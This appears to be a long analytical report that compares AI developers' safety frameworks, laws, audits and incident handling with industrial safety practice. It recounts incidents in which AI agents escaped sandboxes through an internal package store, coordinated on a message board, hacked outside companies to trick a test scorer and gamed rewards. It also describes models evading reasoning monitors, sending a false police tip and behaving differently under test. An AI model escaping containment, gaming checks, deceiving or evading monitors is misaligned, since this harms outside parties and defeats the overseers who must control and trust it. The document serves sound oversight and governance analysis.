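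| Named responsibility | Present: a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions with the chief executive | Present: the chief executive decides, with an advisory group |
| Finding hazards | Present for listed threats, thin for unknown ones | Present for listed threats, thin for unknown ones |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Thin: a "strong argument" for safety, mostly as a recommendation to the industry | Thin: "sufficiently minimize", with no overall figure |
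| Controls | Present, though details may change | Present for High models, unspecified for Critical ones in the 2025 text |
| Management of change | Thin: reports changes in safeguards, generally afterwards | Thin: covers software and the framework itself, not reorganisations |
| Audit | Thin: a yearly outside check of procedures | Thin: a yearly self-assessment, plus outside security audits |
| Correction | Present: staff can report breaches, and the board receives quarterly updates | Present: staff can report breaches, and an incident plan covers investigation |
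| Emergency drills | Absent from the policy | OpenAI gave them lower priority in 2025 |

The entries on change and audit matter most in light of earlier disasters. A management-of-change review happens before an alteration, but Anthropic generally reports a changed safeguard in its next risk report, and these come out every three to six months. The company's yearly outside check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The audits at Buncefield had the same limitation. Anthropic's policy also provides for fuller outside reviews of its risk reports. It requires one if a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the report's public version. Otherwise, it requires one only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for it.

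Neither company's framework requires a risk review before a reorganisation, although unreviewed reorganisations weakened safety at Longford and Texas City. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A management-of-change review would have left a record of who was responsible for each of the team's duties before and after any change.

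Some of OpenAI's more recent rules are closer to good industrial practice than the framework is. When automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a time limit and an action, so an auditor could test it by triggering an unannounced alarm.

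### Grading the documents

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

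Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it matched the best practice found at any of the 12 companies.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
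| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which needs no new science. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Outside governance, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers.

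The absolute scores depend on a benchmark that some of the same researchers had proposed, so the gaps between companies are more informative. Anthropic also rewrote its policy in 2026, after the grading, removing firm commitments but adding regular risk reports, so its score of 34 per cent does not describe the current version.

The grades measure what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. Esso's safety management system would probably have scored well on such a test shortly before the Longford explosion. A low score is more informative because outsiders cannot hold a company to a commitment it has not made.

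The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it did not grade the companies individually. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary and that there was little evidence of how well it worked in practice.

### What the law requires

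The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, not just document them. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to write a framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. The duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

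The European code has already affected what companies write. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its framework. OpenAI's compliance document brings the subject back, but that section calls the approach exploratory and, unlike the sections on weapons and cyberattacks, sets no risk levels.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a maximum level of risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts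 as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments agreed with her removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Like California's law, it requires developers to write a safety document and follow it, but does not require any safety outcome. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind developers in early December 2026.

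### Should companies write their own frameworks?

The best argument for self-written frameworks comes from the Robens committee, which said in 1972 that the people who create a hazard know it best and can change their rules fastest. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, much faster than governments updated factory regulations in Robens's time. Some of the early rules needed changing. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often. If a regulator had written the 2023 tests into law, companies might have had to keep measuring the wrong things.

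A softer promise may also be more honest. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. On this view, the 2026 rewrite made explicit a limit that already existed. This describes the old text fairly, but withdrawing a public commitment damages a company's reputation, and the new policy contains less that Anthropic would have to withdraw.

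The argument against relying on these frameworks is that developers can change rules that become inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) lists several small breaches it found in 2024, including a round of tests completed three days late. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the old schedule led to rushed work. The reason is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the breaches. But NASA's engineers also had a written reason each time they accepted more damage to the O-rings, and a series of reasonable revisions can produce a standard far from the original.

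Competition adds to this pressure. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against competitors', standards could decline across the industry. Vague wording makes such a decline harder to see. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

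OpenAI's delays to Astra in 2026 are the best evidence that a flexible framework can still affect what a company does. OpenAI says that the new security measures were expensive and delayed its research. But it had also just had a serious incident, in which AI agents being tested broke into another company's systems. OpenAI cites both the incident and the Critical threshold as reasons for slowing down, and it is not known how much it would have done because of the framework alone.

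### Safety cases for AI

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards the safety case. Anthropic now thinks that listing the safeguards for future models is too rigid, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It would prefer third parties to judge the argument. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

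Requiring the document before training continues would help avoid what Tim Kelly called the apologetic safety case, which is written after the design is final. This requirement would not remove the confirmation bias that concerned Nancy Leveson. Under both companies' current rules, the developer writes the argument and its own executives normally decide whether to accept it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually rest on one of three claims: the model is unable to do serious harm, controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The first claim is the easiest to test, but it may not hold for the next model. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

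Controls can weaken as well. One of OpenAI's main controls is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at following safety restrictions, but also at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The third claim, that a model is unlikely to try to cause harm, is the hardest to support, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic also warns that AI systems able to automate AI research might do much of the work behind risk assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. Someone preparing the Nimrod safety case could have looked inside the compartment to see whether it had a fire extinguisher, but an AI developer may have to rely on evidence that the model itself helped to produce.

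## What incidents and outside reviews show about AI developers

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own AI agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing. Agents are models that work through long tasks on a computer with little human direction.

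### How the agents got out

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the intended containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without unrestricted internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet and had security flaws that its manufacturer did not know about.

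| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, asking for missing files | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | At about this time, a team saw agents using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | After an alert, responders found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
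| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a new route | Restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to the earlier attack |

The responders on 27 June correctly worked out how the agents were using Artifactory. But in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Similarly, Piper Alpha's night shift started a pump without knowing that a valve was missing.

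The July repair closed specific security holes, but the agents kept looking for others. After regaining internet access, they found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on its live servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed only after agents attacked its own network, eight days after the break-in began.

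OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and separate from one another, but the agents used a single service, Artifactory, to defeat both controls.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

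Many of the agents had been given tasks that they could not solve honestly. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model at OpenAI had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an average unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as an average solved one.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also says that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

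According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Boeing could not limit an NTSB investigation in this way. Because the scope was limited, the independent evidence covers what the agents did, but only OpenAI has given an account of what its staff knew and when.

### OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

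OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service and put two separate layers of network controls around them. Its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding, and OpenAI extended it to training and testing.

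OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the people who expanded the monitoring already knew about the attack. In October, METR reported that outside testing had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state would have to prove these allegations. OpenAI's report gives some support to both sides. In it, the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but also describes real containment measures and attacks that used previously unknown flaws.

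### Anthropic's break-ins and the false police tip

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

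In the most serious case, described in Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

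The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 test runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The Institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

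On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been making up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and had reached a page about the case. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide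 Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip did no serious harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. A safeguard outside Anthropic had therefore stopped it. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

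### Anthropic's estimates of its own risk

Anthropic regularly publishes its own estimate of the risk that its models will act against the company's wishes. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that such behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The rating covered only the models the company had deployed by summer 2025.

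METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

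The lower rate may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic thinks its tests probably have other gaps, and says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. A risk rating may therefore be low partly because the tests missed some of that behaviour.

### Incidents at other developers

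OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their own failures, which makes them easier to criticise than companies that disclose less. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A lack of news about a company's failures is therefore poor evidence that its controls work.

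Some developers would miss many incidents even with good monitoring. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, releases the weights of its Kimi models, so it cannot monitor people who run their own copies.

### Misleading measures and unheeded warnings

At Texas City, a low injury rate reassured executives but did not measure the risk of a major accident. OpenAI's test scores could have misled it in a similar way. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has hacked a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate that data without hacking anything. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. OpenAI might therefore have counted cheating as hacking skill in a test meant to help it design safeguards.

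Rewards during training had also encouraged the wrong behaviour. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a hidden program. The agent got into the place where the program was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the incident. The link between rewards and behaviour is clearer here than in BP's bonus scheme, because training changes a model's behaviour directly, while a bonus is only one influence on a manager. But this evidence does not show that OpenAI's executives relied on a reassuring number, as BP's did.

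Unheeded warnings are the best-documented parallel. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May and the message board in June, but the tests continued. By contrast, when responders found the intrusion on 5 July, they took Artifactory offline the same day, and OpenAI told the manufacturer about the flaw the next day. As at BP, people acted on the warning but addressed only part of the problem.

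The June decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Outsiders do not know how many harmless alerts the on-call staff were handling, or what they thought an agent could do with administrator rights. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

### Assumed conclusions and partial coverage

Anthropic assumed that its hacking tests were offline, much as the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

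The correction came after Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The Nimrod team never reopened its conclusion in this way, so the parallel is only partial. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wider access than OpenAI had agreed to, including transcripts from outside the incident dates and staff who could share confidential information.

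Some safety checks at both OpenAI and Anthropic had only partial coverage. OpenAI had concentrated its reasoning monitors on coding, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing research tests. In April, Anthropic had to correct its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it, to make clear that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system.

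Checking a small sample of transcripts would probably have missed the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. They involved six test runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts it searched, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. In the British tests, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 21 per cent of runs. The two figures come from different tests and cover different degrees of harm, but a good result in one set-up still seems to be a poor guide to results in another.

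Anthropic's newer monitors are better, but they are not independent of the models they watch. One monitor blocks dangerous actions in real time, and it reliably caught the incidents when Anthropic tested it on them. Another reads the model's reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its widest search. Claude might share the errors of the models it was reviewing and overlook the same evidence, and outsiders cannot tell how many cases it missed.

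### Schedule pressure and the November delay

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of Artifactory. In hindsight that was hasty, but outsiders cannot tell whether a deadline was the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays later. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the attack and held back work on Astra. Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests over the summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and argued that the whole industry should slow down. That argument suggests Anthropic felt pressure from its rivals.

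On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. The company postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. BP, by contrast, asked its Texas City refinery for another 25 per cent budget cut after a year with three deaths.

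The delay may have little effect on the pace of AI development, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors do not have to wait. It could still improve safety by giving staff at least six more weeks to fix security problems before the training run begins, though how much they will fix is not yet known.

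## Which industrial remedies suit AI developers

In aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show inspectors that they stay within it. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares these industries with AI and finds that AI developers mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined thresholds. European and Californian law still lets developers set those thresholds. Several industrial practices could make developers' safety frameworks more than promises, though each worked in industry under conditions that AI developers may not meet.

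### Finding hazards systematically

Esso never did a hazard and operability study of the Longford plant that exploded. AI developers say they find hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found no detailed account of a structured method in their frameworks. The paper proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. Analysts using STPA examine the instructions that people and machines give one another and identify how these could lead to harm even if no component breaks.

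The method has four stages. Mylius tried it on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to the company's code and the web. Whether the agent can be trusted is unknown.

1. The analyst lists unacceptable losses and the hazards that could cause them. One loss was the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard was the agent sending sensitive data outside. Reversing the hazard gives a rule, that the agent must not send such data.
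2. The analyst maps who controls what, including the commands that each person, team or program gives and the feedback each receives. Here the map included the agent, the models that monitor it, a human auditor, and a team that maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down.
3. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. The team might fail to shut the agent down, shut it down needlessly, act too late, or keep it off long after fixing the problem.
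4. The analyst asks why each of these might happen. For the late shutdown, Mylius described a team that detects an attempted theft but lets the agent finish some important research under closer watch. Competitors are pressing, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders.

Mylius's paper is dated September 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI let a test continue after agents had taken control of an internal system. A System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) study would have required the company to decide beforehand who could stop the test and on what evidence.

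The best evidence for the method in computing comes from a Google pilot that Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this judgement itself, in hindsight, and it concerned the reliability of online services. Mylius worked from a published sketch of a safety case, not a real company's systems.

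STPA also covers only the parts of a system that are on the map. Mylius assumed that earlier work had supplied a list of 18 hazards. If OpenAI had left its package store off the map, nobody would have asked what agents could do with it. A trial would still be cheap. Mylius suggests that one or two people study a single threat, compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about, and record the cost.

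### Authority to stop work

On an aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations, and in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme the manager responsible for the schedule cannot overrule the safety office. Stop-work authority is useful only if people can use it without being punished or overruled. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend senior safety posts and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who are almost too critical.

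Proposals for AI developers are less detailed on stopping work than on audits. OpenAI's rule for pausing work after an unexplained security alarm is a good start, because it does not depend on one person's courage. Stopping is in one respect easier for an AI developer than for a refinery, because a developer can usually save a training run and resume it later, while restarting a refinery is dangerous, as the Texas City explosion showed.

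The obstacle is that stops delay work. STPA also treats a needless shutdown as a failure, and if most alarms are false, staff will learn to ignore them. A developer could record every stop, the reason for it, whether a manager reversed it and what happened afterwards to the person who called it. If a company ran millions of agent tasks in a year without any stops, that would be a bad sign, for the same reason that Andrew Hopkins distrusted audits that reported only good news.

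### Audits with access to internal records

Auditors at the Buncefield fuel depot checked that a safety management system existed, while auditors in the US Navy's SUBSAFE program inspect the submarine itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends making AI audits more like the Navy's and defines four levels of assurance.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
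|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from outside, plus selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems with safeguards removed, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, including the inside of the models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
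| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could become so by mid-2026. They recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 needed more research. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

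Brundage and colleagues insist on auditing the whole company, because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A developer has many models at once, and good controls on a public version are little evidence that an internal one with wider permissions is safe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so an audit of the company's public products would have missed them.

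Secrecy is a manageable obstacle, since companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, and AI auditors could work on the developer's premises. Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. The proposal therefore includes limits on moving between auditing and working for a developer, a public body to supervise auditors and, at level 3, payment from someone other than the developer. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposal is stricter with auditors than the American offshore rules are.

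At level 2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could find negligence, which was most of the problem at Buncefield and Texas City, but they might not have discovered that BAE Systems was deliberately concealing how much of the Nimrod safety case was unfinished.

### Measuring "we monitor our internal agents"

A developer that promises to monitor its internal agents has said nothing an auditor can test. It would first have to define a serious event, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox, and then report how often monitoring stops one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that monitors cover 80 per cent of agent activity, detect 70 per cent of the serious events within it, and that staff handle 90 per cent of those in time. The share of serious events stopped is

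0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504,

or about half. Other barriers may catch some of the rest. An auditor would need different evidence for each figure.

| Figure | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% covered | Computing records of every agent that ran, matched against the monitoring logs | Serious events may cluster in the part nobody monitors |
| 70% detected | Staged incidents that the monitoring team does not expect, and replays of real ones | Staged incidents may be easier to spot |
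| 90% handled in time | Times of each alert, decision and shutdown, plus unannounced drills | Staff may decide what counted as "in time" afterwards |

The coverage figure is the easiest to misread, because monitoring 80 per cent of activity does not necessarily cover 80 per cent of serious events. If half of those events happen in the unmonitored 20 per cent, the share stopped falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 32 per cent. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's monitoring had such a gap before the Hugging Face attack.

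The precision of the other two figures depends on the number of trials. If monitors caught 70 of 100 staged incidents and staff handled 27 of 30 alerts in time, the overall result could be anywhere from about 42 to 59 per cent because of chance alone, even if coverage were known exactly.

The calculation also shows where to spend money. Perfect detection would raise the share of serious events stopped to 72 per cent, while perfect response times would raise it only to 56 per cent. To stop 90 per cent, the developer would need about 97 per cent on all three measures. A level 2 audit includes interviews, computing records and logs of how staff escalated alerts, whereas a level 1 auditor would mostly have to accept the developer's own figures.

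### Reporting and investigating incidents

Pilots report mistakes to NASA partly because it cannot punish them, and the NTSB decides for itself what to investigate. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI incidents. Its own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was not fully independent, because OpenAI had a say in its scope.

Someone investigating an AI accident would have some advantages over an NTSB investigator. Developers can keep a written record of nearly everything an agent does, and can search it again if the first search misses something, as Anthropic did. Investigators could also reuse an STPA map. Mylius describes a companion method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), that analysts have applied to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If developers gave governments their maps and scenarios before an accident,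 officials could rehearse their response.

Developers may say little because a frank account could help a competitor, an attacker or a plaintiff. California's lawsuit could make other developers more guarded, even if the suit is justified. An AI reporting scheme could follow aviation in waiving penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly, while still letting courts deal with actual harm.

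The threshold for reporting also has to be low. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was far from a catastrophe, but it showed how slow Anthropic could be to notice and report what its model had done.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 persuaded American nuclear companies that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the official inquiry's view was that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to enforce its own standards. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

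INPO mainly evaluates plants on site, accredits training, analyses events and assists operators, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years at the time of the Deepwater Horizon inquiry. INPO also collects data on individual components, power output and events, its executive Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The NRC's chair called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the regulator's own (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

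Membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), companies take INPO seriously because they cannot buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer without joining, and because INPO's inspections affect their premiums. The regulator can also revoke a licence. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

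The results look good. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the Deepwater Horizon commission's finding that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly, which the commission attributed partly to INPO. The United States has also had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. Its roughly 100 reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years in that time, so the true rate is probably below one such accident per 1,500 reactor-years. But the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, so we can't tell from this record how much INPO contributed. Operators also had a financial reason to cooperate, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, by Place's estimate.

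The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted an equivalent of INPO for oil, but the oil industry had far more companies and projects than nuclear power, and used more varied technology that companies wanted to keep secret. AI has few frontier developers, which should make peer review easier to organise, but they guard their methods closely and compete directly. Trout adds that competition law may restrict cooperation and that developers disagree about the risks. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that such bodies can draw on companies' expertise to reduce risk.

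The forum would also have to stay away from lobbying. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the Deepwater Horizon commission thought lobbying had compromised the American Petroleum Institute as a standard setter.

The nuclear industry's newcomers show the risk of relying on voluntary participation. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some said they might join later, and most had never built a reactor. But these companies resemble AI developers more than the older utilities do, and an accident at any one of them would harm the rest.

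Trout would therefore require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they jointly own and that inspects them. The nuclear history he recounts shows how difficult this could be. A 1975 law made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, but they created no effective system for policing one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. That plant's operator also had ordinary liability insurance, which did not prevent the accident. An insurer of AI developers would have no record of major accidents on which to base its prices.

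### Where the analogy weakens

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has countless uses, is hard to detect and changes unpredictably. Hatz answers that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a policy will not transfer to AI. Four differences matter most for industrial remedies.

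AI developers understand their hazards less well than older industries do. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst, but no such calculation exists for what a new model will do when given an impossible task. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that aviation and medical devices have well-tested risk standards, whereas those for AI predate general-purpose models and change too slowly.

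Developers also have no rate of major accidents to check their estimates against. They have far more data on minor incidents than a refinery does, but nobody knows how well these incidents predict a catastrophe. BP also had plenty of injury data, and relying on it led the company to misjudge its risk of a major accident.

Unlike a relief valve, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. This makes model evaluations and the staged incidents in the monitoring example less reliable, but it does not affect checks of whether a monitor was switched on.

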